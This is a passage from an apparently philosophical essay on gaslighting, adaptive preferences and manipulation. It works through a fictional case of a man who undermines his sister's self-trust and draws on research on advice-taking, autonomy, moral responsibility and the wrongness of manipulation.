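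*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The table applies those averages to Mara's sum.

| How Mara sees Tom | *w* | Her chance of finishing | Leaving is worth | Choice |
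|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a poor adviser | 0.68 | 0.64 | 6.4 | Leaves |
| As neither good nor bad | 0.63 | 0.615 | 6.15 | Leaves |
| As a good adviser | 0.52 | 0.56 | 5.6 | Stays |

So Mara might stay simply because she thinks well of Tom's advice, without any gaslighting, and she might be right to. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, a rational person would give advice a weight of about 0.5 when the adviser is as accurate as she is, and more when the adviser is better. A low *w* therefore doesn't prove gaslighting, just as a low estimate doesn't prove lying. In both cases an outsider has to check the grounds, which is also Spear's rule for when to give up trust in one's own judgment.

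A mean weight of 0.3 or 0.5 can also mislead, because it may combine people who split the difference with others who keep their own answer or adopt the adviser's. Mara may keep her own answers until one day in July and then start taking Tom's word for everything, rather than moving gradually from 0.8 to 0.5.

Mara gives Tom's opinion some weight even though he needs a bookkeeper and gains if she stays. Oktar (2025) tested how people respond to speakers with such motives in two online experiments, with 626 and 555 American participants, using financial, property and medical decisions. Participants discounted advice from selfish speakers who stood to gain by manipulating them, but they discounted it less when the speaker seemed benevolent. Tom's kindness about Mara's "muddle" may therefore influence her as much as the moved invoices do.

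### Why a lie is easier to undo

If someone shows Mara that the letter is a forgery, she can go back to 0.8, and leaving is worth 8 again. Exposing the lie may even raise her *w*, because it gives her a reason to discount what Tom says.

Good news about the course affects her much less once her *w* is 0.5. Suppose the college tells her that students like her nearly always pass, and her own estimate rises to 0.9. Tom still says 0.3, so the average is 0.6 and leaving is worth 6, the same as staying. If her *w* falls below about 0.43, she will stay even if her own estimate is 1, because she gives it too little weight for any fact about the college to change her decision.

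The lower weight also affects choices that have nothing to do with nursing. A year later, another company offers Mara a job. Suppose it would be worth 10 if it went well and 0 if it didn't, and staying is still worth 6. She puts her chance of doing well at 0.7, and Tom puts it at 0.4. With her old *w* of 0.8, the average would be 0.64 and she would take the job. With a *w* of 0.5, it is 0.55 and she turns it down. What Tom did the previous summer still affects her choice, even though he is honest this time.

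Mara can lose trust in her memory for invoices without losing trust in her judgment of jobs. Whether the doubt spreads probably depends on how she explains her supposed mistakes. Kappes (2012), in *Mental contrasting and the self regulation of responding to negative feedback*, reports that several lines of research agree that people pursue their goals less well after attributing bad feedback to something lasting and general, such as their ability, while attributing it to something specific and changeable, such as effort, helps them. Hearing "You were tired when you filed that" would leave most of Mara's confidence in other matters intact, whereas hearing "You've been muddled for a while" would encourage her to doubt everything.

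### Why sensible people can lose trust in themselves

A person could protect herself by keeping *w* high whatever anyone says, but then she could never learn that her judgment had really failed. Hinchman (2020), in *The Role of Assurance in Judgment and Memory*, argues that being rational includes paying attention to evidence about one's own reliability, and that gaslighting exploits this. People need others to correct them when their judgment goes wrong, and a manipulator can take advantage of that need.

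Hinchman compares Paula, the wife in the 1944 film, with two women who have short-term memory loss and don't know it. Donna's husband points out her symptoms because he wants to help her. Delilah's husband tells her the same true things for selfish reasons, and would have said them even if they were false. Both women ought to rely less on their memories. Paula's memory is fine, but her husband has given her what looks to her like the same kind of evidence, so she responds much as they should.

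Paula's recovery is harder to explain. Near the end of the film, the detective Brian Cameron asks her questions and believes her answers. "At last I can tell this to someone," she says. This may help her because his belief is new evidence that her memory works. Hinchman thinks that explanation is incomplete, because if evidence were all she needed, she would do better to keep written records of what she had got right.

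He suggests that Paula may also have become confused about what marriage allows. In her world, a husband might accept a dinner invitation on his wife's behalf, and Gregory speaks for her about what she remembers in much the same way. She starts to wonder whether marriage allows this too. Brian treats her memory as hers to report, which reassures her that she had understood marriage correctly all along.

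Hinchman offers this only as a possible reading of the film, and Mara's case mostly fits the simpler explanation. She doesn't know what happened to the invoices, and dated notes would tell her. But Tom runs the firm and may have answered for her so often that she has stopped expecting anyone to ask her. Notes can't help with that, but a friend can, by asking what she remembers and not checking her answer with Tom.

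### Gaslighting as learning

The psychologists Willis Klein, Suzanne Wood and Jennifer Bartz have proposed an account of how self-trust declines over time, in *A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting* (2025). They start from a general theory on which the mind constantly predicts what will happen, notices when it is wrong and adjusts. Popat and Pandey (2026), in *Workplace gaslighting*, describe how the framework applies this to gaslighting:

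1. The target relies on someone close to her to help confirm her view of herself and the world.
2. He creates a surprise, for example by moving something or contradicting himself.
3. He explains the surprise as her error.
4. She could conclude that he is untrustworthy, but her trust in him is well established, so she accepts his explanation.
5. After many repetitions she comes to see herself as someone who gets things wrong, and depends on him to tell her what is real.

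Tom's campaign follows these steps closely. When an invoice isn't where Mara left it, believing that she is forgetful is far less disruptive than believing that her brother sneaks into the office to move it. In the terms of the worked example, each incident lowers her *w* a little, which makes Tom's explanation more convincing the next time.

Scientific American's *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality* gives a real example from a researcher's interview with a woman called "Chandra". During their twelve-year marriage, Chandra's husband deliberately paid bills late and then blamed her when the lights went off. He also called her "crazy" and "paranoid" when she produced evidence of his affairs. She had a job, was studying and did all the childcare, yet he convinced her that she needed him.

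The framework fits such stories well, but researchers have not yet tested it as a whole. In McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025), Klein says he hopes future research will validate its components. Earlier evidence is mainly descriptive. In *A qualitative analysis of gaslighting in romantic relationships* (2023), Klein, Li and Wood surveyed 65 people who said a partner had gaslit them. Their accounts can show what gaslighting looks like to people who have recognised it, but not whether repeated surprises caused the loss of self-trust.

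Klein also says that gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person, but even if that's true, not everyone is equally at risk. Popat and Pandey cite research linking neuroticism and difficulty tolerating uncertainty to greater susceptibility, and Klein expects that attachment style or past trauma may turn out to matter. The experiments on advice support a smaller part of the framework, that people give more weight to advisers who seem competent or kind. But these experiments last minutes, and no ethical experiment could wear down somebody's confidence over months, so the best evidence will probably come from studies that follow people over time, which Popat and Pandey recommend.

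### When the goal itself fades

So far Mara has wanted to be a nurse as much at the end as at the beginning. Only her estimate of her chances, or the consequences of trying, has changed. But suppose her final goal changes too, and after two years at the firm, finishing the course is worth only 7 to her. Even if she still puts her chances at 0.8, leaving is then worth 5.6, so she stays, though nobody has threatened her or forged a letter and her confidence is intact.

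Attention is one likely cause. If Mara spends her evenings rechecking invoices, she has less time to think about patients. Her feelings may change as well. Once she believes she is muddled, she sees a hospital ward as a place where she might hurt somebody, and she dreads the thought of it when it used to excite her. The dread can persist after the belief has gone, just as people may still flinch at a dog they know is harmless.

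Habit can change a person's goals without any false belief. Mara gives up her Saturdays at the hospice because she now sees little point in them. She takes on the payroll, gets good at it and makes friends with the suppliers. Each step is a reasonable way to live with staying, but together they remove most of what sustained her interest in nursing and give her new things to care about.

### Sour grapes

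In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, to explain what he called adaptive preferences, wants that people have adjusted to what they think they can get. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he believes they are out of reach, even though he has learned nothing about them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's idea as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable.

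Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone recognises her limits and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy. Suppose a back injury rules out ward work, and Mara looks for things to enjoy in bookkeeping. She can say what she is doing and why. Colburn (2011) argues that in sour grapes the person must be unaware of the real explanation for her preference. An unconscious process isn't enough, because hunger also arises without anyone deciding to be hungry. The fox's new opinion would be hard to keep up if he knew he held it only because the vine was too high.

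This gives an influencer an indirect way to change a final goal. If Tom convinces Mara that she can't be a nurse, she may talk herself out of wanting to be one, even if he never argues that nursing is a bad job. She might say that nurses are overworked and that she was never really the type. An outsider who took her word for it would wrongly conclude that she had lost nothing.

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested the first part of this process in six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States (summarised in Pedersen 2020, *Greener grass or sour grapes?*). In most of them, people took a practice version of a cognitive test and got good or bad feedback at random. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the experimenters told half the participants they had scored in the bottom 20% and the other half the top 20%, whatever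 their real scores. Participants then predicted how they would feel if they came in the top 10% on the real test.

Those who had received bad feedback expected less happiness from a top score. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. Then everyone received a top score, and both groups were equally happy, so those with bad feedback had underestimated how happy it would make them. The main exceptions were people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

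This is much like the forged letter on a smaller scale. A false report about ability made a goal look less attractive, yet people valued it as much as anyone else once they reached it. But the stakes were low, and the effect only had to last for one experiment. The participants also recovered their enthusiasm by succeeding, not by being told that the first score was false, so a good week on a ward may help Mara more than a letter from the college.

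Sour grapes can also be useful. If the course really were beyond her, wanting it less would free her to pursue something she could have. The harm comes when a person gives up a goal that was within reach, or that somebody had deliberately put out of reach.

### Attacks on a person's sense of who they are

Tom could also change what Mara thinks she is entitled to want, without changing her estimates. Alexander Edlich and Alfred Archer call this tightlacing, after the practice of wearing a corset so tight that it reshapes the body. In *Tightlacing and Abusive Normative Address*, they explain that a tightlacer gives someone a false idea of what she is like that makes excessive demands on her seem fair. A tightlacer need not intend this, as long as it was foreseeable.

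Their main example is a ten-year-old who comes home angry about a teacher and spoils dinner. His father tells him to keep his "ridiculous anger" to himself, because his mother is tired and has enough to cope with. This demand presupposes that a child can switch his feelings off at will, and the assumption is harder to challenge because the father never states it. If the boy apologises, or protests that his mother wasn't really upset, he has already accepted the assumption. After enough of these scenes, he may see his anger as a fault in himself and start suppressing it without being told.

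Tom might ask Mara how she can think of walking out on the family when she has always been the one who puts others first. He assumes that she has no strong wishes of her own, or can easily set them aside. If she comes to see herself that way, leaving will make her feel guilty. If the guilt lowers the value of leaving by 3, leaving is worth 5, the same as under the threat, but Mara now imposes the penalty on herself.

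Tightlacing gives its target a very clear standard and keeps her attention on it, whereas gaslighting would leave her unsure what to think. Tightlacing also treats her as perfectly competent, and therefore fully to blame when she falls short.

Tightlacing may hide a goal without removing it. Edlich and Archer describe a monk, Francis, whose abbot tells him that celibacy is no burden to a good monk. Francis goes on having sexual thoughts and punishes himself for them. If asked what he wants, he might say only what he thinks a monk should want. Similarly, Mara may say she no longer cares about nursing when she means that she is ashamed of caring. Over time, the shame may also make her stop caring, especially if she avoids everything that reminds her of nursing.

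### How a threat can end in a changed goal

A threat doesn't normally change the target's goal, but one that lasts long enough can start the same processes. Suppose the firm withholds Mara's £20,000 for five years. At first she counts the months. Then counting becomes painful, and she stops reading the hospital's job advertisements. She tells people that nursing has got worse. Her work at the firm becomes more interesting to her, partly because she has put more effort into it.

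People can also come to like an outcome they didn't choose. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports two studies of political outcomes for which participants weren't responsible, in which they adjusted how desirable they thought a future event would be. By analogy, Mara may begin to see advantages in a job she can't leave, though the studies concerned public events, not years of pressure from a brother.

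When Tom finally pays, finishing the course is worth 7 to her and leaving is worth 5.6, so she stays. Leaving would have been worth 8 if he had paid five years earlier, so her choice doesn't prove, as he might claim, that she never needed the money to make up her mind. The threat changed what she wanted by keeping her away from it, without her having to believe anything false.

### Would the goal return?

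For a changed goal, the most useful check is to ask whether it would come back if the person's beliefs were accurate. For the forged letter this is simple. Someone shows Mara the real failure rate, and if she enrols, her final goal was there all along. When the damage goes deeper, the order of repairs matters:

1. Correct any false belief, using a source that the influencer doesn't control.
2. Rebuild her trust in her own judgment, or the correction may not register.
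3. Reopen the option, by paying the wages or holding a place on the course.
4. Let her try a little of what she gave up, and allow time for dread or shame to fade.

If Mara's interest in nursing returns at the first step, a false belief was holding her back. If it returns only after she has spent several months keeping her own records, the main damage was to her self-trust. In that second case, someone who stopped after the first step would wrongly conclude that she had lost interest in nursing.

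The check can show that a false belief changed Mara's plan, but not whether anyone deceived her on purpose, because she would return to her plan just as quickly after an honest mistake. If Tom had told her only the truth, there would be nothing to correct, however much her plans had changed.

Whoever carries out the check can also influence the answer. A friend who has always wanted Mara to be a nurse may correct Tom's lies and then keep pressing until she enrols. It is better to give her the facts, leave her alone with them and ask her later. Researchers, including those who study AI systems, can correct a false belief for a random half of their participants and compare the two groups. An outsider judging one person has no comparison group, so they have to rely on what that person said and did before the influence began, and on whether anything else in the person's life has changed since.

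The result is hardest to interpret when the old goal doesn't return. Mara may have adapted so thoroughly that no correction can bring it back. Or she may have found that she likes running a payroll, as she might have without Tom's interference. Her preference for the firm could be just as strong either way, and knowing how it began doesn't settle whether it is now her own.

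## Is the changed goal still the person's own?

Two years after Tom moved the invoices, Mara runs the firm's payroll and sincerely says she wants to keep doing it. A friend tells her that Tom put the idea in her head and that she is a nurse at heart, which Mara finds insulting. To decide whether the wish is her own, some philosophers look at how it fits with the rest of her mind today, and others look at how she came to have it.

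### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt gave the first kind of answer in 1971. People have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't. For Frankfurt, a desire is someone's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. She must also be satisfied with this desire about her desire. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains being satisfied as having no objection to it at some higher level.

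Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thought such a person could meaningfully say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". The test also works well for many guilt trips. If Janice cancels her holiday in Brazil and wishes her father's talk of worry didn't sway her, the desire she acted on wasn't fully hers.

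Another addict might stop objecting to his craving only because he has given up hope of beating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains that Frankfurt came to require active, wholehearted endorsement of a desire, partly to deal with such cases. Mara would fail this stricter test if she were merely resigned to bookkeeping. But if she enjoys running the payroll and is glad that she does, then by this test her wish to run it is her own, no matter what Tom did.

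Frankfurt thought that even someone whose entire character came from a manipulator would be responsible for what she went on to choose. He reasoned that everyone's character comes from circumstances they didn't control, so responsibility depends on the kind of person someone is now and not on how she became that way. McKenna (2012) quotes this argument in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*.

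### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele invented a case to show that history does matter. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about many other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out what Ann values that makes her work so hard. He then has brainwashers secretly give Beth those values and erase her competing ones.

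Beth's new enthusiasm surprises her, and she decides that her old life must have gone stale without her noticing. When she reflects on her values, she endorses them wholeheartedly, so by Frankfurt's test her devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's is. Mele finds that hard to believe. Since the two women now have the same relevant values, he argues, the difference between them must lie in how they got those values. Similarly, two burns can look identical although only one is a sunburn, because only one came from the sun.

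McKenna defends Frankfurt by imagining two women. A god creates Suzie Instant as a thirty-year-old, with values and false memories of having worked to acquire them. Suzie Normal grows up in the usual way and at thirty happens to be exactly like her. If both skip a beloved sister's wedding to finish an article, McKenna thinks it would be arbitrary to hold only Suzie Normal responsible just because she took thirty years to become who she is. Since Beth could have the same psychology as Suzie Instant, perhaps Beth is responsible too.

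Suzie Instant had no earlier values to lose, but Beth did. McKenna grants that the dean has wronged Beth and that Beth, unlike Ann, can't take credit for becoming the person she is. He thinks these facts may explain why Beth's case is so disturbing, even if she is fully responsible for what she now does.

A person may also be responsible for what they do in pursuit of a goal that isn't their own. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that people who hesitate over such cases are responding to a loss of autonomy. Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't require autonomy. Beth could then owe her sister an apology for missing the wedding even if her passion for philosophy isn't really hers. Similarly, if Mara carelessly underpays the roofers, she can't excuse herself by saying that she never freely chose payroll.

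### How the desire arose

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, argues that a person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the action attractive.
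4. Because of the change, either she couldn't bring herself to act otherwise, or her ability to do so rested only on values that the manipulation had also given her.

Another of Mele's characters, Sally, meets all four conditions. She is one of the kindest people alive until psychologists give her a murderer's values overnight, and the next day she kills a neighbor. Mara doesn't meet them, because she always saw some value in staying at the firm and Tom took months to change her mind. But that doesn't show her goal is her own, because Mele describes only one way of losing responsibility, without ruling out others.

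John Christman's 1991 account applies more easily to ordinary lives. As Mele quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Mara would have resisted if she had watched Tom taking invoices out of the cabinet, so her wish to stay isn't autonomous on this account. It would be if Tom had done nothing more than tell her about the night shifts.

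This test is too strict about goals that began badly. Suppose a father bullies his daughter into practising the piano, and at forty she loves to play. She resisted as a child and still thinks she was right to, but it would be odd to say that her love of music isn't her own. Christman later turned to a "non-alienation" condition, which *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) assesses. Roughly, the condition is that a person would not feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on how she got it. The pianist can meet this condition even if she condemns her father's methods.

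### Upbringing, education and conversion

Nobody gives informed consent to their first values, because parents teach children to share, to pray or to support a football team long before the children can judge whether they should. If a desire had to begin with informed consent to be a person's own, hardly anyone's desires would qualify.

Yet Frankfurt's test seems too lenient about goals instilled by some upbringings. McKenna quotes Robert Kane's discussion of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. The members are wholehearted about their lives, and nobody needs to coerce or punish them. Kane thinks their wills still aren't their own, because the people who conditioned them created their purposes.

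Mele tries to separate raising a child from reprogramming one. He imagines Mickey, a nice little boy who is only just old enough to be responsible for anything. If manipulators gave Mickey a little rascal's values overnight and he was unkind to a playmate the next morning, Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. McKenna has argued that it is "just dumb luck" which values children start with, so how they acquired them can't matter. Mele replies that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of what he did and changed some of his behavior, which gave him a little control over his values. This difference seems real, because a child growing up can argue with his parents, copy his friends and change his mind over the years, and Mickey had no chance to do any of this while his values were changed in his sleep.

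An upbringing can damage the abilities a child would need to question it. Daventry's *Seeing Oneself as a Source of Reasons* discusses the true story of Jane Mickelson, whose volatile father and stepmother taught her to put other people's comfort before her own. In college she visited Philip, whom she hardly knew, and he took her to a party that turned out to be their wedding reception. He had told his family that he and Jane were married. She played along for the whole weekend to avoid embarrassing anyone, and later said, "I wasn't me and yet I was."

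Education can also give people goals they didn't ask for. A bored teenager may fall in love with chemistry in a compulsory class. The class also teaches her how to check what the teacher says, and she can drop the subject later. She would have more reason to doubt a passion she acquired at a school that punished questions.

Religious conversion and parenthood can change adults almost as suddenly as the dean changed Beth. De Marco and Cyr note that some defenders of Frankfurt appeal to converts and new parents who report radical changes they didn't foresee or control. A man who found babies dull may discover within a week that his daughter matters more to him than his career. Few people would deny that his love for her is his own. Unlike Beth, he knows what changed him, and he can still remember why his career mattered and weigh it against his daughter's needs. Beth has a false explanation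 for her new enthusiasm, and the values that might have made her question it are gone. Converts vary more, since one may have read widely and argued with friends for a year while another joined a group that kept her away from anyone who might disagree.

It doesn't seem to matter whether anyone intended the change. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally once was. Then a strange electromagnetic storm gives her murderous values like Sally's overnight. If Sally's new values aren't her own, Natalie's probably aren't either, even though nobody set out to change them.

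*Autonomy and History* argues against demanding too much of a desire's past, because many autonomous desires lack proper origins, or their owners never deliberately decided to keep them, or both. Most people, for example, have never decided whether to go on loving their home town. It therefore makes sense to presume that a goal belongs to the person who has it, and to investigate its history only when there is some sign of interference.

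### When reflection itself is damaged

Frankfurt's and Christman's tests both depend on what people think when they reflect. By August, Mara thinks her longing to be a nurse is part of her confusion. If someone asks whether she is happy to want to stay, she says yes and means it. Frankfurt's test gives no clear reason to discount that answer, but Christman's does, because her distrust of herself inhibits the reflection that might have led her to resist.

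*Unlearning Agency* (Metz, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which several men in the Heaven's Gate cult had themselves castrated in the mid-1990s because they believed they had to leave human desires behind to reach a higher level of existence. They were so eager that they flipped a coin to decide who would go first. A psychiatrist who examined one member found no psychotic symptoms and considered his wish "authentic, long-standing, and nonpsychotic in nature".

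Metz thinks the cult had taught its members to stop seeing themselves as people who could or should make decisions. They also came to want no preferences of their own. This is a serious problem for Frankfurt, because that desire is a higher-order one. Someone who has fully absorbed it will endorse whatever the leader wants, so the worse the damage, the more wholehearted she may seem. Beth has lost her values but still sees herself as someone who makes decisions. Restoring her old values would undo what the dean did, but a former cult member also has to relearn that she can decide things for herself.

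Paul Benson, who wrote about *Gaslight* in the 1990s, thought that its heroine, Paula, lacked a sense of being worthy to act, meaning that she no longer considered herself competent to answer for her conduct. Daventry objects that many gaslit people do hold themselves answerable. Paula accepts the blame for stealing her husband's watch, and her guilt helps him control her. On Daventry's view, a gaslit person wrongly stops seeing herself as a source of reasons about facts, morality or both. She can still feel bound by what other people want, but she no longer treats her own perceptions or wishes as reasons.

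Mara's "yes" in August is therefore weak evidence of what she wants, because she may only be repeating Tom's opinion. But Daventry thinks autonomy comes in degrees, and Mara may still know that she hates filing. A friend who dismissed all her wishes as Tom's work would be treating her much as Tom does. It is better to see whether she ever disagrees with him, makes plans without asking him or gives reasons that he hasn't given her.

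### Professor Plum and his manipulators

Derk Pereboom has used manipulation to argue for a much broader conclusion, that nobody is responsible for what they do if determinism is true. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. His argument concerns Professor Plum, who decides to kill White in four different cases:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning selfish enough that he decides to kill.
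2. Manipulators program Plum long in advance to reason selfishly, and he lives an apparently normal life until he kills.
3. Plum's community trains him from childhood to reason that way.
4. Plum comes to reason that way in an ordinary deterministic world, with no manipulators.

In each case Plum responds to reasons and acts in line with his higher-order desires, so he meets conditions that many philosophers consider sufficient for responsibility. Pereboom says Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no two neighboring cases differ in any way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his action in every case.

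McKenna replies by starting with the ordinary Plum. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to say that he isn't responsible, so she should be undecided about him. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, she should also be undecided about the Plum with the button. This reply stops Pereboom's argument from settling the matter, but it leaves people unsure about a case that most of them thought was easy.

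Neither side helps much with Mara's case. If determinism is true and Pereboom is right, she isn't responsible for what she does in her payroll job or for what she did as a nurse, and Tom isn't responsible for gaslighting her. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a more useful disagreement about why manipulated people seem unfree. Some philosophers think it is because they lack ultimate control over their actions, and others think it is because manipulation has damaged their psychological capacities. Such damage varies from person to person, and an outsider can look for signs of it.

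### From new characters to guilt trips

The dean's treatment of Beth is global manipulation, in which someone implants or rewrites most of a person's values. Philosophers usually imagine this being done through brain surgery, magic or an implausibly efficient form of brainwashing. Guilt trips and lies usually change one belief or feeling and leave the rest of the person as she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether these ordinary tactics might still take away some freedom on a smaller scale. It says that few people have explored the connection, and names only Long (2014) and Todd (2013) as exceptions.

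An important difference is whether the person still has values by which to judge the new goal. Othello wants to kill Desdemona because of Iago's lies, but he never stops caring about whether she is guilty. When he learns the truth, he condemns what he has done by his own values. Beth has no values left that would lead her to condemn her new life. Gaslighting and cults fall in between. Metz points out that real brainwashing is slow, messy and resistible, so a large part of the old person may survive, although she may not trust that part of herself.

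Ordinary manipulation may also reduce responsibility without removing it. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* suggests that even a complete reversal of someone's values, like Sally's, might only lessen the blame she deserves. If so, a weekend of guilt probably doesn't completely excuse Janice for breaking a promise to the friend she was going to travel with.

### Would she keep the goal if she knew?

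We can combine the most useful parts of these accounts by asking whether the person would keep her goal if she knew exactly how it arose and trusted her own judgment again.

For Mara, this means telling her about the invoices, giving her time to recover her confidence and then asking whether she still wants to do the payroll. She might say that what Tom did was disgraceful but that she likes the work and wants to carry on. In that case the goal is now hers, even though he started it, and he has still wronged her. Or she might realise that she wanted the job only because she thought she was unfit for anything else. This is a different question from whether her old goal would return, because she might regain her interest in nursing and still prefer the payroll, or lose interest in both.

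The check has several limits:

- **Beth might pass it.** If someone told her about the dean, she would judge the news by the values he gave her, and might even be grateful. Asking what the old Beth would have said is no solution, because many new parents and converts would fail that test too. The check works only if enough of the person's earlier values survive.
- **Anger can distort the answer.** Mara might give up the payroll simply because it was Tom's idea, and miss it a year later. It is worth asking her again once she has calmed down.
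- **She may have nothing to go back to.** If the college will no longer take her, she may keep the payroll as the best job left, or out of sour grapes, so she should answer as if the place were still open.
- **Few people know themselves that well.** Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, discusses the worry that accounts based on reflective endorsement demand more self-knowledge than most people have. Mara may be unable to explain why she likes payroll, but plenty of people who have never met a manipulator couldn't explain why they like their jobs either.

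## When and why such influence is wrong

Suppose Mara learns everything about the invoices and decides to keep the payroll job anyway. She can still say that Tom wronged her, but since she likes the job, it isn't obvious what her complaint is. Philosophers give competing explanations of what makes manipulation wrong. They also disagree about how strong the objection is, because some manipulation seems justified.

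### How strong the objection is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases of manipulation. In one, an FBI interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. In the other, a woman has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but now feels tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away.

The strictest view, which few philosophers accept, is that manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences, much as Kant thought lying was. This view implies that an interrogator who can find a bomb only by manipulating a suspect should let it explode.

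A more moderate view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh that one. On this view, the interrogator did the right thing, but he should have used an honest method if one would have worked as well. This seems right about the friend too. If reminding the woman why she left would have been enough, that would have been better than playing on her guilt.

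Alternatively, manipulation may be only *presumptively* wrong, meaning that in some circumstances the objection to it disappears instead of being outweighed. If the need to find a bomb removes the objection, the interrogator has no moral reason to prefer an honest method, even when he has one.

Marcia Baron defends a combination of the last two views. She holds that some settings cancel the objection, as when a footballer feints or an actor plays on the audience's feelings. In other settings the objection stands, but other considerations can outweigh it. This fits ordinary judgment well, since nobody expects a footballer to feel even slightly sorry for feinting, but the friend may owe the woman an explanation once she is safe.

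The interrogator's case is harder to classify. Sophie Gibert discusses a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. She points out that the negotiator owes the hostage taker no apology or compensation, and infers that the manipulation involved no wrong, not even one outweighed by the hostages' safety. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the police owe him no apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up clearly needs a justification. The interrogator likewise seems to need a justification for manipulating his prisoner, and the bomb provides one.

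### Harm and lost autonomy

Harm is the most obvious reason manipulation is wrong. Iago's lies lead Othello to kill his wife, and Mara loses her confidence and a place on a course because of Tom's campaign. But manipulation can benefit its target, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. If harm were the only objection, nobody could complain about the nurse or the friend. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* finds something objectionable even in certain attempts to make someone feel better.

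A defender of the harm explanation can point out that well-meaning manipulators often misjudge what is good for the other person. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) objects to manipulation on welfarist grounds (how well people's lives go) because it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. Mara knows much more than Tom about what she wants from her life, so he is likely to choose badly for her even if he means well. This is a good reason for a general rule against manipulation, but it doesn't explain what is wrong when the manipulator does know better, as the nurse does.

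Sunstein's other objection, a Kantian one, is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The objection applies to the nurse because her patient ought to decide about his medicine by thinking about his heart.

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has little to do with why manipulation is wrong. A manipulator usually leaves the target to make her own choice, and his plan depends on her making it. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, explains that, for Buss, the target would have acted the same way if natural events had produced the same misleading evidence. If a college clerk had mistyped the failure rate in a genuine letter, Mara would have weighed the figure just as carefully and stayed for the same reasons, and nobody would say the clerk had taken the decision away from her.

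Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation. Much of it is benign or even valuable, and her main example is courtship. Someone who waits a day before answering a message, to avoid seeming too keen, is managing the other person's feelings. Many people would be sorry to lose this part of falling in love.

One reply is that autonomy takes more than the ability to choose. When Mara is given a false failure rate, she still has her own values and still reasons well, but she can't use them to get the life she wants. By this standard the clerk reduced her autonomy too, so the reply has to add that Tom's act is wrong because he did it on purpose. As for courtship, a defender can say that manipulation isn't wrongful when the people involved would accept it. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, also disagree with Buss about whether autonomy helps to explain what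 is wrong with deception.

The friend poses a different problem, because she manipulates the woman into sticking to a decision the woman made for herself. A teacher might also manipulate a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and teaches her to think more critically. Both seem to increase the target's autonomy. A defender could answer that they reduce it briefly to increase it later, which would explain why the friend was right to act and also why an honest method would have been better.

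### Using someone's own reasoning

Renzo's later work on why manipulation is wrong explains the difference between Tom and the clerk without claiming that Mara was any less able to choose. The clerk had no plans for her, but Tom wrote the letter so that her caution about her grades would keep her at the firm. Kant held that people must never treat one another's humanity merely as a means, and he considered the capacity to reason central to humanity. In Renzo's view, a manipulator uses that capacity, which makes manipulation an especially clear violation of Kant's rule.

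This seems to fit selfish manipulators better than kind ones, since the friend is serving the woman's goal rather than one of her own. Renzo replies that the friend is still imposing an end, that the woman should achieve her goal, and isn't treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

That is convincing about the nurse, whose patient never asked for help with his decision. But if the woman had told her friend, when she first left, "Do whatever it takes to stop me going back," the friend would be following her instructions, and most of the objection would disappear. Renzo could accept this, because the woman would have decided in advance how to pursue her goal.

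### Mistakes, rights and relationships

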